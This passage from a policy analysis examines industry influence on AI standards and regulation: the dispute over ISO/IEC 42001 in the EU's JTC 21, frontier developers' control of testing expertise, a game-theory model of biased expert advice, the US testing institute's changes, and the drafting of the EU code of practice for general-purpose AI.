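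The decision clears the Commission of neglecting its duties but doesn't establish who shaped the standards. The first standard had already been in legal force for six weeks when the decision was made.

### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

Outsiders can rarely compare what JTC 21's participants wanted with what the committee wrote. A dispute over quality management offers the best opportunity. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and SC 42 had just finished ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21's official scope, as listed on iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes both considering international standards for adoption and supporting European law and values, and these two aims conflicted in this case.

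An expert who sat on both committees told the Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use 42001. A company that already had a 42001 certificate, or was preparing for one, would have had much less work in Europe. The Observatory also reports that Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited 42001 in SC 42, where she now leads the group on foundational standards, and was JTC 21's editor for the same subject. An editor has to carry out the group's decisions, so her editing roles are evidence of access but not of influence over any clause.

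One objection was that risk in 42001 means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the hiring tool's bias against older applicants would cost its maker an expected €1 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and fixing it would cost €3 million. A company that considers only its own risk would leave the bias in place. Under the Act, it has to count the harm to the applicants, even if none of them sues. The expert said nobody had challenged the international definition in SC 42 until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

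Another objection was that 42001 deals with how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two in a presentation:

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for the organisation's processes, with controls it can select |
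| Procedures for managing data | Controls it can select |
| Monitoring of the system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing |

BSI sells standards and could profit from a new one, but the Commission also ruled 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 agreed to write its own standard, following the international text line by line where it could and departing from it where the Act required. The resulting standard, EN 18286, covers all of Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

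If the expert described the companies' position correctly, they lost on the main point even though they had arrived first, knew the subject best and had a finished text to offer. However, the only evidence of what they wanted is one anonymous account, their written comments are confidential, and they may have won many smaller points in the line-by-line work. In May 2025 the committee also agreed to hold a ballot on adopting 42001 as an ordinary European standard. Adoption would give companies no presumption of conformity with the Act unless the Commission chose to cite the standard.

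Mattli and Woods would have expected the companies to win, because demand from outside was not broad, though consumer experts did take part in EN 18286 from the beginning, as ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the outsiders had an ally in the Commission, which could measure the draft against the Act and refuse to give it legal effect. Mattli and Woods allow for public officials who take up the public's cause, but they say less about officials who can also reject the result.

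The case fits Lall's argument about timing better, because someone could still reject the text. Lall had legislatures in mind. The European Parliament and national governments can also object to a harmonised standard, but here the Commission's veto was enough.

The early work mostly survived where the Commission did not object. By June 2025 JTC 21 had published 11 documents, eight of which came from ISO and IEC. Its dashboard in late 2024 showed that more than a third of the standards in progress were highly similar to international ones. Seven of the international standards had a listed editor, and six of those editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. Many of the adopted texts are vocabulary and guidance, on which companies and the public may not disagree. But the vocabulary included the definition of risk, which SC 42 had used for years before anyone in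 a position to object noticed the problem.

### Late standards and a later law

The argument over 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. Its officials reviewed the drafts that February and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. By June, the drafts on quality and risk management had reached a committee ballot, but those on data sets and conformity assessment had not.

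In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. They allowed a standard to go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry, without the usual formal vote. For the most delayed drafts, they let a small group of editors and active experts finish the text before returning it to the working group. The second measure could affect access, because the most active experts are likely to be people whose employers pay for their time. Skipping the formal vote is a smaller loss for the unions and consumer groups, which never had a vote, but it removes one chance for them to persuade a national body to object.

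The Commission also proposed changing the law so that the high-risk rules would apply only once the standards and other support tools were available, as ETUC reported in its December 2025 newsletter. This would have given the drafters some control over when the rules began, because a company on the committee that disliked the Act could have delayed them by raising further technical comments.

Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to its recitals, the delay was partly due to the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

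| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay may amount to an exemption for some products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for systems meant for public authorities. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the high-risk requirements for as long as its maker does not significantly change the design.

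Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level, but nobody has produced evidence of this. Companies gained from the delay, but they would also have gained if the committee had simply had too much work, and smaller firms complained that they did not know what the law would require. The delay therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

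EN 18286 gained legal effect when the Commission's decision citing it became applicable, which Digital Policy Alert dates to October 14, 2026. It was the first standard to gain legal effect under the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). When it came out in July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still to come.

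Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies turn down its request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that falls short, for instance on fundamental rights. Providers that follow a common specification get the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. The Commission would have to consult an advisory forum that includes companies, academics and civil society, so the groups without a vote in JTC 21 would at least start on more equal terms. It would also need technical knowledge that it has so far taken largely from the committee's experts.

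The power to adopt common specifications could have been a useful threat, but the Commission has been reluctant to use it. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. If the remaining standards are late again and the Commission has not changed its mind by December 2, 2027, providers of hiring tools will have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, with whatever guidance it offers.

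## Expertise and the frontier developers, 2023 to 2026

Only a few companies can build a frontier model, and they largely decide who may examine it before release. People who write standards for these models therefore depend on those companies for much of what they need to know. Hiring tools are easier to study independently, because many companies build them and a university department can buy one and test it.

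### What outsiders lack

A hypothetical test might measure whether a model can break into 100 practice networks. The public version refuses many harmful requests, so a failed attempt may show only that its safeguards work. To learn what the model can do without that interference, testers need a copy with the safeguards reduced. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, says developers frequently supply it with such copies. Most other outside testers can use only the public version.

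Testing also takes computing power. If each attempt cost $50, ten attempts on each of the 100 networks would cost $50,000 for every new model. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics often depend on working with companies because universities lack the computers to study large models. Governments could pay for their own tests, but the US government has spent little. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

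Records of what has gone wrong are even harder to get. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, agreed to share information with one another about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the agreement as the first of its kind. Members can learn from each other's incidents, but a standards committee has to ask for this information and may not know it exists.

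Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped make a virus could help someone else make one. That same month the Forum published a scheme that sorts biological test results into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. But the scheme reflects what the Forum's member companies think they should disclose.

### How knowledge turns into text

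A company that has already run a test can offer a committee a draft clause that specifies what to measure. Suppose a model breaks into 15 of 100 networks on its first attempt and 45 within ten attempts. Under a limit of 20 networks, the developer may release the model if the standard counts only first attempts, but must withhold it if the standard counts all ten. Both measures are defensible, and outsiders who have not seen the data may not know how much depends on the choice. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

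Definitions can have a similar effect. The Forum published its first issue brief, *What is Red Teaming?*, in October 2023, and another in May 2024 on how to measure the computing power used in training. California's law on frontier AI later used that quantity to decide which models it covers. However, the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations had already appeared in a presidential order of October 2023, so the Forum did not invent it.

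Companies can also supply government with staff. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies sometimes pay for government posts that have no public funding. One interviewee said that having more technical staff in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because the staff favour their sponsors, or because they can spot unworkable proposals.

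### From a company policy to a state law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, developed with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) identifies it as the first policy of its type. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous abilities, promises to test for them, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model turns out to have them.

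At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. By December 2025, 12 companies had done so. That year California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The bill's backers wrote in a California State Senate press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did.

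This looks like Lall's first-mover advantage, since the law kept the main choice in the 2023 policy, which was to let the developer decide which test results are acceptable. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. In early 2024, a former congressional staffer had suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices, because this would cost them little and force competitors to adopt the same practices.

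Other facts fit a more favourable account. SB 53 exempts smaller companies, so it does not keep start-ups out. A developer now faces penalties if it breaks its own framework. Anthropic also asked that developers be required to give more detail about tests and safeguards than the bill required. And METR, which had no model to sell, helped to develop the original policy.

Anthropic now keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework, which the company describes as an evolution of its earlier practices, covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the policy may go further. This separation lets the company change its more ambitious promises without changing its legal obligations.

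Lawmakers could have started from a text other than the companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now uses these frameworks as a point of reference, and assesses them against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance. But in 2023 nobody had yet adapted such practices into a tested procedure for language models, so lawmakers relied on the companies' frameworks partly for convenience.

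### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out universities, charities and most companies. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. All six board members listed in the Forum's annual report work for member companies, four of them in policy or public affairs.

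The Forum overstates its part in creating safety frameworks when it claims a "key role in pioneering" them. Anthropic's policy came out only two months after the Forum's launch, and the Forum did not publish its first brief on what a framework should contain until November 2024. Its main contribution has been to turn several companies' policies into common guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 briefs and five technical reports issued by the end of July 2026, on subjects from thresholds to outside assessments. In November the Forum added a draft scale for rating the danger of methods that bypass a model's safeguards, which Tom's Hardware describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

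It is also a founding member of the US government institute's consortium and has commented on four proposals from that institute or its parent agency. Its operating revenue was only $3 million in the 2025 financial year, but it can draw on its members' engineers and unpublished results. No one has compared its comments with the final government texts, so its influence on them is unknown.

### Why a biased expert gives vague advice

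*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a different outcome. The model can describe a committee that has to set the limit for the break-in test and asks a developer for advice.

The limit lies on a scale from 0 (no break-ins allowed) to 1 (all 100 allowed). The right limit, t, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the developer knows it. If the committee sets the limit at a, its loss is (a − t)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The developer wants a limit laxer than t by b, so its loss is (a − t − b)². Both sides know b, and the developer can say anything about t because nobody can check.

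Suppose b is 0.1 and the right limit is 20 break-ins. The developer would prefer 30. If the committee believed whatever number the developer gave, the developer would say 30. If the committee expected this and subtracted 10, the developer would say 40, and the committee would have to subtract 20. No exact figure is credible, because the developer can offset any correction by exaggerating more.

The developer can still credibly say "low" or "high". Let x be the point that divides the two. After "low", the committee's best choice is the middle of the lower range, x/2. After "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. A developer for whom the right limit is exactly x must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would gain by moving the dividing point. Its preferred limit, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the committee's two choices:

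x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the dividing point x is 0.3, and the committee sets a limit of either 15 or 65 break-ins. When the right limit is 20, the developer wants 30, so it says "low" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. If b is 0.25 or more, x falls to zero or below and the advice is worthless. Three credible messages are possible only if b is less than 1/12, so the maximum is two when b is 0.1.

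Contrary to capture theory, the committee's limits in this model are right on average, because it allows for the developer's bias, b. The limits are still less accurate than they could be, which hurts both the public and the developer. The developer would be better off if it could prove that it was telling the truth. Limits become systematically lax only if the committee underestimates b or lets the developer set them itself.

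Even letting the developer set the limit can make sense. The limit would always be 10 break-ins too high, but it would rise and fall with the correct one. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that when an expert's bias is small, handing over the decision often works better than asking the expert for advice.

### What a second expert changes

The next case adds a government institute that is unbiased but knows much less. It can tell only whether the right limit is above or below 50 break-ins. The table shows the committee's average loss, where lower is better.

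| Who decides, and after hearing whom | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Committee, after the developer's advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Developer | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Committee, after the institute's advice | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Committee, after the institute's advice and then the developer's | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

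The institute's crude advice is more useful to the committee than the developer's, even though the developer knows the exact answer. When the developer's bias is 0.2, relying on the institute's advice is also better than letting the developer decide. An independent tester can therefore be useful without matching the companies' expertise.

A second adviser can also help, even if it is biased. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies a decision-maker who hears from two experts in turn. In the model, consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. A safety charity that wants too strict a limit could therefore improve the committee's decision, while a second developer might add nothing.

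A committee could get more useful answers from rival developers by asking them separately and at the same time, and promising to adopt the stricter of their two figures. If one company told the truth, the other would gain nothing by exaggerating. But both would do better if they agreed to add 10, and an association that publishes a common industry view on thresholds gives its members an easy way to coordinate. The model gives committees a reason to want separate answers, but it is not evidence that the Forum's members have ever colluded.

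Developers' advice is also easier to check in practice than in the model, because a committee can ask for test logs. But developers often don't know the right limit either, and committees can only guess at the developers' bias.

### Where developers take their advice

Established technology companies are very active in formal standards bodies, but Roberts and Ziosi heard in their 50 interviews that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent. The absent companies have no tradition of standards work, and one participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with it. They also have little incentive to learn, because their models work without an international safety standard. Companies like OpenAI instead join bodies that work faster and write documents similar to standards.

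Roberts and Ziosi build on this division when they propose leaving the specifics to consortia and government institutes. They call settled issues "trailing-edge" and newer ones, such as methods of testing models, "leading-edge", and they want the bodies that handle each to work as partners. When they wrote, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other groups, were already liaisons to SC 42, but the government institutes' links to the formal bodies appeared weak.

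Limits such as the 20 break-ins would then be set without ISO's votes and public enquiry. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's faster procedures risk corporate capture because they involve less scrutiny. That concern applies at least as strongly to a consortium with no comparable procedure. Their proposal therefore depends on the government institutes being strong enough to balance the companies.

They chose interviewees from formal bodies, rival organisations and users of standards, because people who write standards have an interest in promoting them. But they asked only about fairness in language models, and do not claim that it represents other subjects. Values differ sharply on fairness. One interviewee noted that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to count break-ins. Ziosi also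 had a part in one of the newer institutions. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists her among the vice-chairs of the independent experts who drafted the EU code.

### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues asked more directly about capture. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts in government, research and civil society, mostly American, and asked how industry influenced AI policy. The most common answers were:

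- setting the agenda, including default standards and measures (15 interviews);
- direct advocacy, such as lobbying (13);
- influence over academic research (10);
- control of information (9).

Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point. Most worried about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One suspected that companies were deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which outcomes counted as capture.

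The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The study is best read as a record of what informed outsiders believed shortly before the first laws on frontier AI.

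Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a much more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying and "standard setting in consortia", then searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. They urged policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture, and their method cannot support a claim about its extent. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around major AI events. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, so the result depends heavily on the choice of articles. Two people independently labelled the mechanisms in each article. Their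 labels matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion.

The two studies also define capture differently. Wei and colleagues require both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public interest, much like Carpenter and Moss. Birhane and colleagues count the mechanisms themselves as capture, including breaches of privacy or copyright law. A consortium that sets practices without other stakeholders meets their definition even if its standard is excellent. Their greater alarm is therefore not evidence that capture increased between 2024 and 2026.

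### The government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The institutes come closest to the unbiased expert in the model, since they have technical staff and no product to sell.

Government institutes have gained more access to developers' models. The American institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But the American agreements are voluntary, so the institute needs the companies' permission to test their models and has a reason not to offend them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government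 test AI models* also points out that the institute has no permanent legal standing.

The institutes' tasks have changed with their governments. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI's new tasks included helping companies develop voluntary security standards and looking for hidden flaws in foreign systems. It also became the industry's main contact in the government, so it now had to test the companies and maintain good relations with them. Testing models for dangerous abilities remained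 central to its work, though.

In April 2026 the Trump administration appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Burns gave up Anthropic shares to take the job, but was forced out after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The removal could have been a precaution against industry influence or a move in that dispute. The episode also shows how hard it is to hire people who understand frontier models and have never worked for a company that builds them.

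In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. That September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November, CAISSI had no permanent head, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared that the administration might alter or play down findings to please the industry, while others thought that the centre could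 gain influence and money.

The developers do not seem to have caused CAISI's decline. Security officials pushed for more control, while OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power and later asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. A simple version of capture theory does not predict that a company will defend the agency that tests it. One explanation, from the advice model, is that a developer benefits when someone credible can confirm its claims. A less flattering possibility is that OpenAI preferred a civilian tester it knew to security agencies that might delay its releases.

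Whatever the reason, the end of publication matters for standards because committees drafting tests can't use findings they don't see. An institute that reports only to the White House may still improve the government's decisions.

### Safety groups funded by philanthropy

In Mattli and Woods's theory, an unorganised public needs entrepreneurs, and philanthropically funded safety groups may fill that role. METR helped develop the first company framework, and the research group SecureBio built a 322-question test of whether a model can help with laboratory work on viruses. Unlike most consumer organisations, such groups can afford to write a first draft.

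Critics regard these groups as another narrow interest. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices. Some critics thought the fellows would draw attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from discrimination and other present harms. The frameworks also emphasize catastrophic risks. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

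Developers and their investors also fund some of the outside research on testing. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that helped to pay for SecureBio's test, is supported by the Forum's four founding companies and by donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the previous manager announced its own closure. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part. The Forum, an association of developers, therefore helps to choose which outside research on testing gets money, alongside donors with a financial interest in one of the developers.

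This overlap weakens the groups' claim to be independent, but it doesn't show that the research is biased. SecureBio's test could reveal abilities that developers would rather not find. The groups would be most useful to a committee when they are willing to ask for limits that the developers oppose.

It is unclear whether these groups speak for the public. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79 percent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models, so concern about safety extends beyond a few donors. But "safety" can mean protection from engineered viruses, unfair hiring tools or job losses. Foundations also fund work with other priorities. Birhane and colleagues' laboratory, which emphasises rights and corporate power, has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate, among others. Demand for regulation therefore has more money behind it but less agreement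 on what to regulate, and under the theory, broad demand requires such agreement.

### When reliance on developers is capture

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, and a committee that ignored them would write worse tests. Relying on them is easiest to defend on questions of method, such as how many times a model must attempt a task before its success rate stabilizes, because another laboratory with the same access could repeat the work and find any mistake.

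The number of break-ins the public should tolerate depends partly on facts about attackers and defences, but also on how much risk people will accept in return for a more useful model. Engineers at a frontier developer have no special authority on that trade-off, and their employer gains from a lax limit. The Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds covers both technical questions and judgements about acceptable risk. It gives guidance on the evidence needed to judge a model and reports an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities may call for stronger safeguards.

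Funding complicates even the technical side of standard-setting. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued that a proposed testing body would need mostly industry funding to afford skilled staff and computers, according to The Straits Times. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, replied that the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with Google, which is a reason to be cautious about Gomez's motive but does not refute his objection.

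Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the safety frameworks are not yet a proven case of capture. Anthropic said publicly that it wanted a law based on disclosure, and it got one. Nobody has shown that a law with fixed limits would have made the public safer, and those limits could have been badly wrong because people knew so little about testing in 2023. That defence should weaken as outsiders learn more, though they will learn more slowly while the American institute does not publish its assessments.

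## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies directly to frontier models, unlike JTC 21's standards for high-risk systems. Its drafters published three earlier versions before the final text and explained many of their changes. Outsiders can therefore compare what companies and campaigners asked for with what they got. Confidentiality mostly prevents this comparison for SC 42 and JTC 21.

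Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on these duties, and the code is meant to supply it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have such models.

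### Thirteen experts and a thousand stakeholders

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The nine who led the three groups responsible for the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office selected the 13 for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests.

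The chairs wrote the text, and the other participants could only comment on it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, small businesses, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, gives a lower figure for participation. It reports that more than 1,000 expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

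The dates below come from Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), and the response counts come from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Date | Step | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Opening consultation closes | 427 |
| November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| March 2025 | Third draft | Comments due by March 30 |
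| July 10, 2025 | Final text | None invited |

Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the comment period for the second ran over Christmas. A company with a policy department in Brussels could manage this more easily than a charity where one person followed the whole process. Despite the tight schedule, the chairs missed the Act's deadline of May 2, 2025, by more than two months.

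### Workshops for the developers

Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 of those reportedly invited, nearly half, were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The remaining 350 or so organisations were limited to online working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through a polling tool, voted on one another's, and normally heard answers to the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or type comments during meetings. Sources said that participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said that by then the organisers would consider only minor changes.

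Participants also had difficulty coordinating. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and resorted to writing down the names on the screen to look for allies. The council made its own complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). In Mattli and Woods's terms, the venue was open, but its design made it harder for a broad coalition to form.

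Google complained of the opposite imbalance, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Others did outnumber developers, but one workshop with the code's drafters probably gave a participant more influence than many plenaries spent on mute.

There is a reasonable case for holding separate workshops with developers, though it does not explain why the other participants could not read the minutes. The developers had to follow the code, and they knew things about their models that the chairs needed to learn. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up codes, and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

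The complaint also covered the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought the second contractor, Intellera. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had several large technology companies among its paying members. According to the investigation's sources, the consultants collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. With more than 300 submissions per round, a summary could affect which arguments the chairs noticed, but nobody has presented an example of a distorted one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

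In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). This complaint was separate from the Observatory's later one about JTC 21. The Commission had not replied to the investigators when they published their findings in April, and in June they were still accusing it of not responding to their concerns (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). In its July announcement, the Commission emphasised the 13 independent experts and the breadth of the consultation. The chairs' best answer is in the drafts, where they gave their reasons and said they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, though this answers a charge of secrecy better than a charge of unequal access.

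The drafting was least open in its final three months, when the chairs finished the text in private after comments on the third draft closed. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access at this stage. The American government had also objected to the code.

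### How to score influence

Unequal access matters most if it changed the text. Political scientists often study whether it did with a method called preference attainment, which compares what each party asked for with the outcome.

Suppose a first draft sets a limit of 20 break-ins on the hypothetical test with 100 practice networks. Developers ask for 60, safety groups ask for 10, and the final limit is 30. One common score is 1 minus the distance between request and outcome, divided by the length of the scale. The developers are 30 points from their request and score 0.7, while the safety groups are 20 points from theirs and score 0.8, so the safety groups appear to have won. But judged by the change from the first draft, the developers won, because the limit moved 10 points towards their request and away from the safety groups' request.

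Strategic overasking explains part of the discrepancy. If the developers always wanted 30 and asked for 60 to leave room for bargaining, their true score is 1. Looking at the direction of change avoids this problem, because exaggerating a request does not alter its direction, but it misses any concessions already in the first draft. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that the chairs held a workshop with the developers before writing it, so the draft probably reflected some of their views.

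The provisions below are stated in words rather than numbers, so readers can judge only the direction of change. The final wording comes from the chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every developer must assess | Six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Five: automated research becomes part of loss of human oversight | Four: discrimination moves to a longer list of examples to consider |
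| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only for risks where the developer lacks expertise or cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on sale | For systemic risks in general, unless the model is as safe as a known safe one or no qualified evaluator can be found |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release | By the time of release | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
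| Publication | Safety framework and reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents such as model cards | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Serious incidents | Report incidents and near misses without undue delay | Near misses become optional | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The next table compares these changes with what each side wanted. The evidence comes mainly from the chairs' notes in the second draft and from lobbying papers that the Observatory obtained.

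| Provision | Developers' requests | Other participants' requests | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Google and Microsoft: make discrimination optional | Rights groups: keep risks to fundamental rights mandatory | Developers, though less than in the third draft |
| Outside evaluation | Avoid strict mandates | Mandatory testing before release | Safety and civil society groups, compared with the second draft |
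| Safety report | Nothing that resembles prior approval | None documented | Developers |
| Publication | Lighter duties | None documented | Developers |
| Serious incidents | Clearer definitions | Clearer definitions | Both |

### Discrimination leaves the list

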